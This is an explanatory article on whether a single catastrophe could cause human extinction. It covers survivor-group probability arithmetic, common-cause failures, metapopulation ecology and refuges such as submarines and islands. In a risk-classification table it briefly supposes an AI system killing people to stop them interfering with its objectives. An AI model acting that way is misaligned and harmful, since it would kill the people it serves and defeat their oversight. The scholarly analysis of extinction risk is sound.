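# Could a single catastrophe cause human extinction?

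## What would it mean for one catastrophe to cause human extinction?

Human extinction is the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*. The possible causes that researchers discuss most often include nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Several of these could kill billions of people, but a body of work in philosophy, economics and risk analysis holds that most catastrophes, however large, would leave survivors somewhere. Testing that view requires distinguishing "extinction" from "collapse" and "existential catastrophe". People often use these terms interchangeably in public discussion, although they describe outcomes with very different numbers of people alive.

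### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Extinction is the strictest of these outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts it as complete only when no living human remains. A population that can no longer have children is therefore not yet extinct, and predicting that it will be requires assumptions about biology and about what technology could still do. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) raises two further complications. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the worry is that it will die out early. *Homo sapiens* could also evolve into descendants that count as a new species, which would end the old one without any disaster. Neither case bears on whether a catastrophe could cause extinction.

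A global catastrophe is an event that does severe damage to people across the whole world, whether or not it threatens extinction. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, uses a threshold of roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to a review by Baum (2009). The 1918 influenza pandemic was well above that threshold, killing tens of millions of people. Ten million deaths would be about one person in 800 today, so showing that an event would be a global catastrophe does very little to show that it could cause extinction.

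Civilisational collapse is the worldwide failure of government and of the systems that supply food, water and power. Every collapse in history has been regional. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, mentions Sumer, the Roman empire, the Pueblo peoples and the Maya, whom a century of reduced rain apparently drove from their cities despite their long experience with drought and irrigation. He defines social collapse as a fall in productivity out of proportion to the disturbance that caused it, and describes two ways it can happen. First, modern production needs many specialised systems at once, so a long failure of electricity or transport alone can bring down the rest. Second, people in a severe crisis have less reason to protect their reputations. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe may take one when his life depends on it, which leads others to expect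 theft to go unpunished and people to stop investing in anything that could be stolen. Civilisation can collapse in these ways while a great many people survive, as the Maya have.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Greaves gives several examples in which humanity survives. After a nuclear war or a pandemic, a much smaller population might live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to control the whole world permanently, with billions of people living under it. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

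Collapse is therefore an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers, and nobody living through it could be sure of that. Greaves makes the same point about a world dictatorship that seems permanent at first. Extinction, however, is certain to be permanent. Whether an event could cause extinction does not depend on how much worse extinction would be than the death of nearly everyone. That is a moral question, and some philosophers deny that extinction would be bad at all.

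### Where one catastrophe ends and another begins

A single catastrophe is one initiating event and everything it causes. A war and the resulting famine are one catastrophe, but an unrelated asteroid strike a century later would start another.

A catastrophe's consequences must count as part of it because they may cause most of the deaths. Hanson suspects that after a very large disruption, the resulting social collapse would cause most of the damage. A definition that included only the blast and fire of a nuclear war would leave out the famine, which is the part that could plausibly reach people in countries that were not bombed.

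However, chains of consequences have no natural end. Greaves imagines someone who helps a stranger across a road. The delay changes who is born, and a century later one of those people sets up a permanent tyranny. Did the helpful act cause an existential catastrophe? One remedy she considers is to count only causal chains that are reasonably predictable, or that would survive small changes in the starting conditions. That restriction suits the present question well. A war that filled the upper atmosphere with smoke would damage harvests almost however it was fought, so the resulting famine counts as part of the same catastrophe.

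A compound catastrophe consists of two or more separate initiating events whose effects combine. *A Singular Chain of Events*, a 2009 scenario by Tonn and MacGregor, is an example. In the first block of events, the human population falls within a few years. In the second, civilisation and technology are lost, and in the third, global environmental events occur for which the remaining people are unprepared. The last human dies of asphyxiation by the year 3000. According to Beckstead's summary in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), the separate triggers include the destruction of the world's oil reserves, an avian influenza pandemic and a supervolcanic eruption.

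Beckstead leaves combinations of disasters out of his analysis. The number of combinations grows very fast as the list of possible disasters lengthens, but each is improbable if its events are largely independent. If two independent events each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a given century, the chance of both happening that century would be one in a million.

Treating catastrophes as independent is a large assumption. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) warn that two global catastrophes in close succession might cause extinction when neither would have alone, because the first weakens the defences against the second. They give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion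 prevented the usual precaution of using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

One kind of case is hard to classify. Suppose a nuclear war destroys industrial civilisation, the survivors never rebuild it, and much later an asteroid that an advanced society could have deflected kills them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would attribute the extinction to the war, because it permanently removed a capability that humanity needed. Under the definition given above, it is a compound catastrophe, since the asteroid was coming anyway. This narrower definition has an advantage here, because some further disaster is bound to arrive over a long enough time, and the broader definition would therefore count almost any unrecovered collapse as a cause of extinction. Ordinary misfortunes, however, do not count as separate catastrophes. If a hard winter kills the last sixty survivors, the cause of extinction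 is the catastrophe that reduced humanity to sixty people.

### Extinction at once and extinction later

A catastrophe can cause extinction by killing everyone or by leaving survivors without the ability to sustain their population. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call these direct and indirect extinction. Indirect extinction may have environmental causes. Dust from an asteroid impact could prevent farming for many years, or some environmental change could keep births below deaths until nobody remained. It may also have social causes, if the survivors lose some ability they need for long-term survival. That kind of decline could take hundreds or thousands of years.

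The table shows how far a terrible death toll can be from human extinction, for a starting population of 8 billion.

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

Even the disaster in the first row would be unprecedented, but it would leave about as many people as were alive in the mid-1700s. Each additional nine in the percentage divides the number of survivors by ten, but never reduces it to zero. The last row leaves 8,000 people, a little below the roughly 10,000 that Hanson gives as the initial size of the human species.

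Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a catastrophe that killed 99.9999% of people would still be only an indirect extinction risk, because the survivors would also have to fail to recover. They add that anything able to kill so large a share must have some way of reaching practically everybody. How a catastrophe reaches people therefore matters almost as much for such a risk as it does for direct extinction.

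The totals also don't show where the survivors are. Eight thousand people in one fertile valley have neighbours, partners and a division of labour, but they may not keep any of these for long if they are split into four hundred groups of twenty separated by oceans. Hanson assumes, purely as a reference point, that a hundred people living near one another could preserve humanity, but he thinks it might take many thousands if they were spread across the Earth and unable to meet. Whether the bottom rows of the table end in extinction therefore depends on the minimum viable population, meaning the smallest group with a good chance of lasting for many generations.

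### The argument in premises

The idea that a global catastrophe would usually leave survivors developed in a debate about refuges, places whose occupants are unusually likely to survive one. Jason Matheny's article *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) proposed a permanently occupied refuge on Earth as a possible safeguard for the species. Hanson's 2008 chapter in the Bostrom and Ćirković collection linked the case for refuges to social collapse and to differences in people's ability to withstand disaster. Beckstead then asked which people were already well placed to survive, and in which of the proposed catastrophes a purpose-built refuge could make a difference. By 2020 the subject had widened from refuges to defences in general, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sorted into prevention, response and resilience. Resilience here means humanity's capacity to avoid extinction once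 a global catastrophe has happened.

None of these works sets the reasoning out in quite the following form, but it runs through them:

1. People are very numerous, live dispersed over the whole planet, and live in many different ways.
2. A catastrophe can cause extinction directly only if every survival path fails, a survival path being a way in which some group could live through it.
3. Few events can make every survival path fail.
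4. Therefore few catastrophes threaten extinction directly.

People are numerous and dispersed, but the variety in how they live does more to protect them from extinction. Some groups have no outside contact for months at a time, and others keep several years' worth of food. Hanson explains that if everyone had about the same resistance to a disaster, an event slightly stronger than one that killed most people would kill them all. But if resistance varies widely, the last survivors are much harder to kill than the average person, and extinction takes a far stronger event. Evidence about isolated peoples, submarine crews and the owners of stocked shelters shows how wide the variation is.

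The second premise follows from the meaning of extinction, but anyone who predicts extinction must explain why survival and adaptation would fail. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about AI, observing that even an unprecedented global disaster does not by itself imply that everyone dies. The word "directly" matters because survivors might die out later. Genetics and the history of small founding populations are relevant to that possibility.

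Most of the disagreement concerns the third premise, which does not follow from the other two. Survival paths that look separate may share a weakness. Farming villages in the Andes and Siberia have no contact with each other, but both need sunlight, and dust in the upper atmosphere could ruin both harvests. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one shared cause defeats many otherwise separate safeguards, and any calculation that treats scattered groups as independent will understate this risk. Researchers test the premise against climate damage using models of nuclear winter and extreme warming, and against impacts and eruptions using the geological record. Epidemiologists have to determine whether a disease could reach people whom almost nobody visits. A deliberate actor, human or not, who tries to reach everybody creates what the literature calls an agency risk. This is a different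 problem because such an actor can anticipate where survivors would go.

"Few" also allows exceptions. Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, argues that an asteroid 100 kilometres across may make the Earth inhospitable and so cause human extinction. Such an impact would be a single catastrophe in the full sense, but the argument still holds as long as events like it are rare among the catastrophes people have reason to fear.

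Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion concerns only one part of the risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability that a given risk causes extinction within some period as

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that it causes a catastrophe at all, g the probability that this catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. Take an invented case in which c is 10%, g is 50% and e is 0.1%. The chance of extinction is then 1 in 20,000, although the chance of a global catastrophe is 1 in 20. The argument from survivors is a claim about e, and mainly about the part of e that comes from everyone dying at once. It gives no information about c or g. A world with fifty possible catastrophes, forty-nine of them with a negligible e, could still face a high risk of extinction if the fiftieth were both likely and able to reach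 everyone.

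## Why is killing everyone so much harder than killing almost everyone?

A catastrophe that kills 99.9% of people may still be very unlikely to cause extinction, because every surviving group would also have to die out. If the groups' fates are independent, the probability of that falls quickly as the number of groups rises. The more their fates are linked, the weaker this argument becomes.

### The calculation

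Suppose the survivors live in n separate groups, each with the same probability q of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the probability that two particular groups both die out is q × q, and the probability that all n of them do is

P = q^n

If each group has a 90% chance of dying out (q = 90%), independently of the others, then two groups both die out 81% of the time. Ten groups all die out 35% of the time, and a hundred groups all die out about once in 38,000 times.

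In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez uses what she calls a toy calculation to find out how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. She starts with 8 million survivors, one in a thousand from a population of 8 billion, then sets q at 99% and varies the size of the groups.

| Number of groups | People in each | Groups expected to survive | Chance that all die out |
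|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 80 | practically zero |
| 800 | 10,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 | 100,000 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 8 | 1 million | 0.08 | 92% |

The third column, n × (1 − q), is the number of groups expected to survive, and it explains the last column. When q is close to 1, q^n is very nearly e^(−n(1 − q)), so the chance of extinction depends almost entirely on that number. The chance is below 0.1% when eight groups are expected to survive, but above a third when fewer than one is.

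Every row has the same 8 million people, but extinction is more likely when they live in larger groups because Rodriguez holds q, each group's chance of dying out, at 99% throughout. This assumes that a million people together are no safer than ten thousand alone, which is far more pessimistic about the larger group. If a group of 100,000 were instead equivalent to ten independent groups of 10,000, it would die out with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. A group of a million would die out with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. All the rows from 800 groups down would then give the same chance of extinction, 1 in 3,000, instead of rising to 92%.

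*The emergence of the rescue effect* (2014), which simulates a population spread over many patches of habitat, reports that patches with larger populations died out less often, partly because large populations better withstand a chance run of deaths or failed births. But environmental shocks tend to hit everyone in a patch at once, and people who live in one place may drink from the same river or depend on the same harvest. A million people in one river basin are therefore likely to be safer than 10,000 people there, but less safe than a hundred groups of 10,000 spread across different continents.

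### Is 99% plausible?

A 99% chance that a group dies out is much worse than a 99% death rate within it. If 99% of a group of 100,000 died, 1,000 people would remain, which is the top of Rodriguez's range of 100 to 1,000 for the minimum viable population. The group would die out only if practically nobody in it could find clean water, grow or catch food, and survive any epidemics and fighting that followed.

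For groups of 1,000 or fewer, each group's exact chance of dying out hardly matters, because there would be so many groups that some would almost certainly survive even if that chance were 99%. Rodriguez can imagine a single drought, nuclear meltdown or natural disaster killing everyone in a group of 10,000, but she thinks such events are too rare to justify 99% and would go no higher than 90%. For groups of 100,000, she would go no higher than 80%. She finds it implausible that a group of a million would have a 99% chance of basically everyone dying.

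She proposes those ceilings for a harsher catastrophe that leaves only 800,000 people. If the survivors were in 80 groups of 10,000, each with a 90% chance of dying out, all the groups would die out about once in 5,000 times. If they were in eight groups of 100,000, each with an 80% chance, all would die out almost 17% of the time. With 8 million survivors in 80 groups of 100,000, the same 80% chance per group would give about a 1 in 57 million chance that all died out.

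All of these ceilings are judgements. Nobody has observed how often groups of 100,000 people survive without industry after a global disaster, and Rodriguez accepts that reasonable people might disagree with her about q. But when there are many groups, extinction remains unlikely across a wide range of values for q. It becomes more likely than not only if q exceeds 99.9% with 800 groups, or about 92% with eight.

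### When groups share a cause of failure

Reliability engineers have long worried about multiplying probabilities in this way. Suppose a power station has two emergency pumps, each of which fails once in every thousand times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million times. But if one failure in twenty comes from something that disables both, such as a flood in the room they share, they fail together about once in 20,000 times, which is fifty times as often. A third pump in the same room would barely help.

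Losing both pumps to one flood is a common-cause failure. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, uses this term mainly for connections between components that a safety model does not already explicitly include. A model that includes the power supply to both pumps will account for a power cut, but it may well leave out the possibility that a technician fitted the same faulty seal to each.

The same correction can be made to the survivors' arithmetic. Let s be the probability that some shared cause kills every group, and suppose that otherwise the groups live or die independently. Then

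P = s + (1 − s)q^n

For example, with 800 groups, q at 99% and s at 1%, the chance of extinction becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00032, or about 1.03%. That is roughly thirty times the original figure, and about 97% of it comes from the shared cause. Doubling the number of groups would lower the total only to 1.00%, while halving s would lower it to 0.53%.

With only eight groups, the same shared cause would raise the chance of extinction from 92.3% to 92.4%. Shared causes therefore matter most when the chance of extinction would be low if the groups' fates were independent.

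Rodriguez thinks it is fairly reasonable to assume that groups of survivors would face independent risks after a very large loss of life. Competition for food would encourage people to spread out, and the breakdown of transport would keep an epidemic or a war in one region from reaching the next. The groups would also differ in ways that affect their prospects. One might be mostly farmers and another mostly lawyers, and some might include many people immune to a particular disease.

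Rodriguez also says that her figures understate the risk if different groups' chances of dying out are linked, and she gives reasons they might be. A nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight, would be milder in some regions but would affect every group. Survivors everywhere might share the same shock and distrust of strangers, making cooperation harder. If only a small part of the Earth remained habitable, such as a region of Australia, a single drought or attack might reach everybody.

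Broken transport separates groups of survivors, which makes their fates more independent. But an event that has just killed 999 people in every thousand has already crossed oceans, and its lasting effects, if it has any, are the obvious candidate for a shared cause of death among the remaining groups.

### When the uncertainty is shared

Groups can have linked fates even if no single event strikes them all. Suppose nobody knows how hard life would be after some catastrophe. Conditions might be manageable, giving each of 800 groups a 90% chance of dying out, or dreadful, giving each a 99.99% chance. Assume the two possibilities are equally likely and that, whichever is true, the groups live or die independently. These numbers are also only an illustration.

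Under manageable conditions, the loss of all 800 groups is practically impossible. Under dreadful conditions, its probability is 0.9999^800, or about 92%. Overall,

P = ½ × 0.9^800 + ½ × 0.9999^800 ≈ 46%

Averaging the two values of q first gives about 95%, and raising that to the power of 800 gives a number with seventeen zeros after the decimal point. The average is a good estimate of what will happen to one group, but it is useless for all of them together, because nearly all the danger comes from the possibility that q is very close to 1.

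In this example, learning what happened to some groups changes the odds for the others. Suppose the first fifty groups we hear about have all died out. If q were known, the remaining 750 would have the same prospects as before. Because q is uncertain here, the news raises the probability that conditions are dreadful to more than 99%, and the probability that the other 750 groups will also die out to about 92%. Bäckström, He and colleagues, in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, describe the equivalent effect in nuclear safety systems, where common-cause failure makes the probability of some failures depend on the state of other components.

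Both illustrations are cases of a more general formula. If the groups might share any of several conditions, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

P = p₁q₁^n + p₂q₂^n + …

A shared cause that kills everybody is a condition in which q, each group's chance of dying out, is 100%. With 800 groups, a condition in which q is 99% adds only 1/3,000 of its own probability to the overall chance of extinction, while one in which q is 99.9% adds 45%. The chance of extinction is therefore roughly the chance of conditions that hardly any group could survive.

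One further thing that all the groups share is the argument about them, which might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A)

Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall chance of disaster is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. A flaw rate of one in a thousand is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large biomedical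 database would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

For 8,000 groups of 1,000 people and q = 99%, the formula q^n gives about 1 in 10^35. This estimate isn't credible, because the chance that the groups' fates are more closely connected than the formula allows is vastly greater, as is the chance that q is wrong. Ord and colleagues add that such corrections matter mainly for very small estimates. They would hardly change an estimate of 45%, but they would almost always raise one near zero.

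The arithmetic of separate groups gives a strong reason to discount catastrophes that would have to defeat hundreds of groups one by one, but no reason to discount one that made conditions unsurvivable everywhere. It therefore doesn't prove that humanity is safe. Judging whether such a catastrophe is possible means examining causes that could affect every group at once, which raising a number to the power of 800 leaves out.

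### Correlated failure in animal populations

Ecologists have a good deal of evidence about how populations in separate places die out together. They call a set of such populations a metapopulation if individuals sometimes move between them. One of the best studied is that of the Glanville fritillary, a butterfly that lives in about 4,400 dry meadows in Finland's Åland islands. The butterflies often die out in individual meadows, but the metapopulation persists because butterflies from elsewhere recolonise empty meadows and good years in one area offset bad years in another.

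*Metapopulation dynamics in a changing climate* (Kahilainen, van Nouhuys and colleagues, 2018) compared 23 years of butterfly counts with monthly weather records. Numbers in different parts of the islands increasingly rose and fell together. Rainfall from spring to late summer affected how fast the populations grew, and the weather conditions that mattered had also become more alike across the islands. The researchers tested whether increased butterfly movement or a parasitic wasp could explain the trend, but neither matched it. The evidence is a correlation in one species, and it concerns a rise in the risk of extinction rather than an extinction. Still, it shows that thousands of separate sites can become less independent even if the distances between them stay the same.

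According to Kahilainen and colleagues, populations can lose their independence when they experience the same environmental conditions, when individuals move between them, or when a predator or parasite ranges across several of them.

Populations that rise and fall together lose the ability to rescue each other. In a predator-prey model, *Spatial synchronization and extinction of species under external forcing* found that populations under a common outside shock could synchronise before they died out, leaving no thriving population to resettle the empty places. This happened even when the shock acted on only some of the places, as long as the populations influenced one another. However, the outcome depended on the sign of a parameter of the local dynamics, and with the opposite sign the species tended to resist extinction.

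Movement between populations lets survivors recolonise places where everyone has died, but it can also spread harm between them. *The interplay of extinction and synchrony in the dynamics of metapopulation formation* (2021) calls this tension a fundamental contradiction in the theory, and argues that a metapopulation (a group of populations linked by movement) must balance the two effects to last. People would face the same trade-off after a catastrophe. Groups too small to last on their own would need contact with others to find partners, but visitors might bring disease.

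In *Extinction rates of established spatial populations*, Meerson and Sasorov (2010) show mathematically how connections between populations can turn the loss of one into the loss of all. They model a chain of neighbouring sites where individuals are born, die and migrate at random, with no outside disaster. If small populations tend to grow, the expected time to extinction increases exponentially with the number of sites, as one would expect from q^n.

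The result changes if populations below some threshold tend to shrink, which ecologists call an Allee effect. When the effect is strong, a chance collapse in one stretch of the chain can spread in both directions until nobody is left, so adding sites no longer brings an exponential gain in safety. In an extremely long chain, adding sites even reduces safety because a fatal collapse has more places to start, so there is a best size for a refuge. The model requires rapid migration between neighbours, so it describes groups on separate continents poorly. It better fits a region of villages that depend on one another for seed, tools and marriage partners, where the failure of a few could cause the rest to fail.

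### Five ways to reach everyone

A global catastrophe can kill everyone only if something connects the fates of people who are far apart. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify extinction risks by this connection.

| Class | How the catastrophe gets everyone | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquity risk | It is present everywhere that people are or plausibly could be | A deadly burst of gamma rays from space strikes the entire planet |
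| Vector risk | People carry it with them | A pandemic has a long enough incubation period to spread everywhere and is deadly enough to kill those it reaches |
| Agency risk | A deliberate actor tries to reach everybody | An AI system kills people to stop them interfering with its objectives |
| Habitat risk | The environment can no longer easily support human life | Dust from an asteroid impact prevents farming for many years |
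| Capability risk | Society permanently loses an ability that it needs in the long run | A new social structure leaves people unable to adapt to changed circumstances |

Ubiquity, vector and agency risks threaten direct extinction, while habitat and capability risks threaten indirect extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider whether a catastrophe could reach everyone by chance, without any of these mechanisms, but set this aside because it would take extraordinary bad luck. Under the formula q^n, their reasoning holds as long as there are hundreds of groups. If a catastrophe has already left only eight groups, chance becomes a serious danger.

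Distance offers no protection against a ubiquity risk. A lethal toxin dispersed through enough of the atmosphere would reach the remotest villages as well as capital cities, so the number of villages would not matter. Only physical barriers or a limit to how far the toxin spread would help. In the notation used above, s is close to 1 once such an event has happened, and the remaining uncertainty is whether it ever will.

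A vector risk spreads between groups along the routes people travel. Two cities joined by daily flights are nearly one group, while an island that nobody visits may be entirely separate. Disease is the obvious example, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also mention harmful ideas and technological devices that people take everywhere. A vector can kill most of humanity by spreading along busy routes and still fail to cause extinction because it doesn't reach the most isolated groups.

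An agency risk breaks the assumption of independence in a different way, because the actor can learn. Finding one hidden shelter may reveal where to look for the next, and a group that escapes the first attack may face a second. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also include cases in which someone tries to reach everybody for another reason and kills them by accident. One example would be giving everyone on Earth a medical treatment whose lethal effect appeared years later.

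Habitat risks usually act through q. Failed harvests make survival harder for every group, though less so for a fishing community than a grain-growing one. Uncertainty about how long the damage will last applies to all the groups at once, as in the illustration with 90% and 99.99%.

Capability risks are the slowest and the hardest to identify. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not sharply separate the capabilities humanity cannot do without from those it can. The distinction between capability risks and habitat risks is also inexact. Roughly, a habitat risk damages people's surroundings, while a capability risk damages their society, or possibly their biology or psychology.

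One kind of event can belong to more than one class. A nuclear war is a habitat risk if the resulting cold kills everyone by ruining harvests. It is a capability risk if people survive the cold but never rebuild, and a later disaster kills them. In that second case, the common cause is the loss of industrial society, and preventing extinction would mean rebuilding it in time.

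## Who is most likely to survive, and would purpose-built refuges help?

The people best placed to survive a global catastrophe include submarine crews, the inhabitants of remote islands and peoples who avoid contact with outsiders. Almost none of them live this way to preserve humanity, but several researchers have proposed building refuges for that purpose. How much these refuges would help depends on how often they would save humanity when the already isolated groups would not.

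### Refuges that already exist

| Refuge | What it protects against best | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss public shelters | Blast and radioactive fallout | Food runs out within months, and nobody lives there in normal times |
| Government bunkers | Nuclear attack | An enemy may target known sites, and officials may not get inside in time |
| Submarines at sea | Fallout and epidemics on land | Food runs out in about three months, and few women are aboard |
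| Largely uncontacted peoples | Epidemics carried by travellers, and the loss of industry | They have little immunity and no large food reserves |
| Remote islands | Epidemics and distant wars | Tsunamis, infected birds and visiting ships can reach them |
| Polar stations | Epidemics, while nobody is arriving | They depend on imported supplies |
| Subsistence farmers | The loss of trade, fuel and electricity | Their own harvests may fail |

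Switzerland has unusually extensive shelters for ordinary citizens. Beckstead, using sources published between 1986 and 2011, counts 300,000 communal bunkers, with room for the whole population of 7.6 million and a million more. They hold four and a half months of food and basic fuel. A 1978 law requires residential buildings to have a shelter that could withstand a 12-megaton explosion 700 metres away, but people who build single-family houses usually pay a fee instead. The stored food would last through the worst of the fallout, but not through the loss of several harvests. People would also have to reach a shelter in time, and anyone who arrived with an infection would bring it inside.

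At least nine countries have bunkers from which a government could go on working during a nuclear war. The United States spent billions of dollars on its network and still keeps much of it secret. The public learned of a bunker for Congress under a West Virginia hotel only when a journalist exposed it in 1992. Beckstead doubts that officials would have time to get inside once missiles were in flight. The occupants might also be unable to repopulate, since the builders of one major site, Mount Weather, originally planned it for men only. Private shelters add a little capacity. Radius Engineering, an American company, had built 1,100 by 2010 and estimated that 10,000 people on three continents had access to one.

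Submarines are harder to find than bunkers. In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), Turchin and Green estimated that the world had 130 to 150 active nuclear-powered submarines, and guessed that 35 to 70 were at sea at any time. They make their own electricity, oxygen and fresh water, so food limits how long they can stay submerged. The longest known time underwater is about three months. A crew that sailed before an epidemic began would escape it by avoiding ports. But nearly all submariners are men. In 2016 the US Navy selected 50 women for its largest submarines, the Ohio class. Two crews take turns on each vessel, so most of those women would be ashore at any one time. Turchin and Green concluded that the crews of the time could not have sustained a population.

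Beckstead cites an estimate by the advocacy organisation Survival International that there are more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples. Outsiders have met most of these groups at least once. Their isolation leaves them vulnerable to common diseases, but it also makes it harder for a new disease to reach them, and they already know how to live without industry. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean try to kill anyone who approaches, and they apparently came through the 2004 tsunami unharmed. There are probably fewer than 100 of them, but Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, think they might carry on unchanged if the rest of humanity disappeared.

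Turchin and Green compare fifteen islands as possible refuges, and think one of the best is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. It has no airport, and the round trip by ship from Réunion, 3,000 kilometres away, takes 28 days. Its mountains would protect people from tsunamis, and the main island has edible plants and animals. About 45 people live there, at a scientific station. It has no large trees, so survivors would lack timber for ships and might never leave. New Zealand is much easier to reach, but Turchin and Green think it could maintain at least mid-twentieth-century technology without outside help. Refuges can also be on continents. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes research that treats China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the first two years of COVID-19.

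Polar stations resemble remote islands but have less food. Some receive no visitors for months in winter, which would protect their staff from an epidemic elsewhere, but they can't last indefinitely without deliveries. Subsistence farmers far outnumber the people in every other kind of refuge and would lose the least if trade and electricity disappeared, but they depend on the weather and could catch diseases from their neighbours.

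Several years without harvests would threaten nearly all of these groups. Even those with stored food don't have enough to last that long, and people who can live without industry store little. However, Beckstead points out that the world would still have grain stockpiles, livestock, fisheries, wild animals and the food in shops and homes. Some survivors of a global famine might therefore be people who happened to control a grain elevator.

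### The case for building more

Hanson argues for refuges because a disaster might leave too few survivors rather than none. He starts from the observation that many kinds of disaster seem to follow a power law, in which the probability that an event's severity S exceeds some level s is

P(S > s) = k × s^(−α)

The constant k sets how common such disasters are, and α sets how quickly they become rarer as they get worse. For deaths in war, α is about 0.41, so wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 2.6 times as rare.

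Nobody can observe how this law continues once the deaths it predicts exceed the number of people alive, so Hanson has to make an assumption. If everyone were equally vulnerable, his figures would give a chance of roughly one in a thousand each year that nobody survives. He prefers an assumption under which vulnerability varies widely:

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

Here T is the total population, D is the number of people who die, and S is the severity of the event. An event with S equal to T kills half the population, and one 99 times as severe kills 99%. Reducing 8 billion people to 100 would take an event about 80 million times as severe as one that kills half.

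On this second assumption, the annual chance that everyone dies is below one in three million, while the chance that fewer than 100 people remain is one in 500,000. Hanson assumes that humanity needs 100 people living near one another to survive, so in his example at least five-sixths of extinctions begin with somebody still alive. A refuge could prevent those extinctions. The same curve implies that halving the number of survivors needed would reduce the risk of extinction about as much as making such disasters 25% rarer.

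Hanson offers these numbers as an illustration. He got them by extending a curve fitted to ordinary wars far beyond any war on record. The two assumptions about vulnerability also give chances of extinction that differ by a factor of about 500, and the data on past wars cannot show which assumption is right.

Hanson proposes a refuge of secret rooms deep in a mine, with supplies and some way to watch the surface and block the entrance. He would fill it with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, because a hundred people could not run an industrial economy and their machines would soon break down. The occupants might take turns living in a protected area outside to keep up their skills. Hanson also suggests testing the idea by isolating people near a refuge for long periods to see whether they could return to a simple way of life. A sperm bank might make up for a shortage of genetic diversity.

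Engineers who cannot foresee every way a ship might sink still provide lifeboats. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, thinks underground refuges could similarly protect against catastrophes nobody has imagined. A good safety barrier is sufficient on its own and doesn't fail for the same reasons as the others, and Jebari thinks refuges could meet both criteria. They would be isolated and self-sufficient, and people would live in them all the time, because a disaster may come without warning and someone who enters at the last minute may carry a microbe that has not yet made them ill. Each change of occupants would bring the same risk of infection unless newcomers first spent a long time in quarantine.

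*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) sets the most demanding standard, a "surface-independent" refuge that is completely isolated from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. This isolation would protect the occupants from both the catastrophe and desperate survivors outside, but it makes ordinary tasks such as feeding them difficult. Stored food takes up room that people need. Plants would provide food and improve the air, but growing them might require some connection with the surface. Chemical synthesis of food uses less energy, but the occupants might not enjoy eating it.

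A sealed underground refuge also has to remove heat from people and machines, or it will slowly become too hot to live in. Baum and colleagues suggest running pipes through the surrounding rock, or building in ice or beside flowing groundwater. Digging deeper for better protection makes the problem worse, because rock gets roughly 25°C hotter with each kilometre of depth.

The sea would carry the heat away, which is one reason Turchin and Green favour submarines. They propose converting an Ohio-class vessel when the navy retires it. Its 24 missiles weigh 1,416 tonnes in total. If supplies of the same weight replaced them, and each of the 155 people aboard used 5 kilograms a day, the supplies would last

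1,416,000 ÷ (155 × 5) ≈ 1,827 days

or five years. Turchin and Green think that five years is also about the longest a submarine could last without an overhaul in port, because of corrosion and marine growth on the hull. They add that the crew could spend much of that time at the surface if conditions there allowed it.

Turchin and Green estimate that converting an existing submarine into a refuge would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. A new submarine designed as a refuge would cost $2 billion, and a fleet of about ten would cost $100 billion. A cheaper option, at up to $100 million, would be to leave military submarines in service but recruit as many women as men and carry seeds, books and survival equipment. They think this could create 20 to 60 refuges. All these prices are preliminary estimates based on the cost of existing submarines. They also estimate that a submarine refuge,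 once in place, would have only a 1 to 10% chance of ensuring human survival, depending on the catastrophe.

### Three conditions for a refuge to matter

Beckstead describes building a refuge as a bet that three things will all be true. A global catastrophe occurs, the people in the refuge survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when people outside could not have done so without them. The benefit is therefore a product:

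benefit = P(catastrophe) × P(occupants survive it) × P(recovery depends on them)

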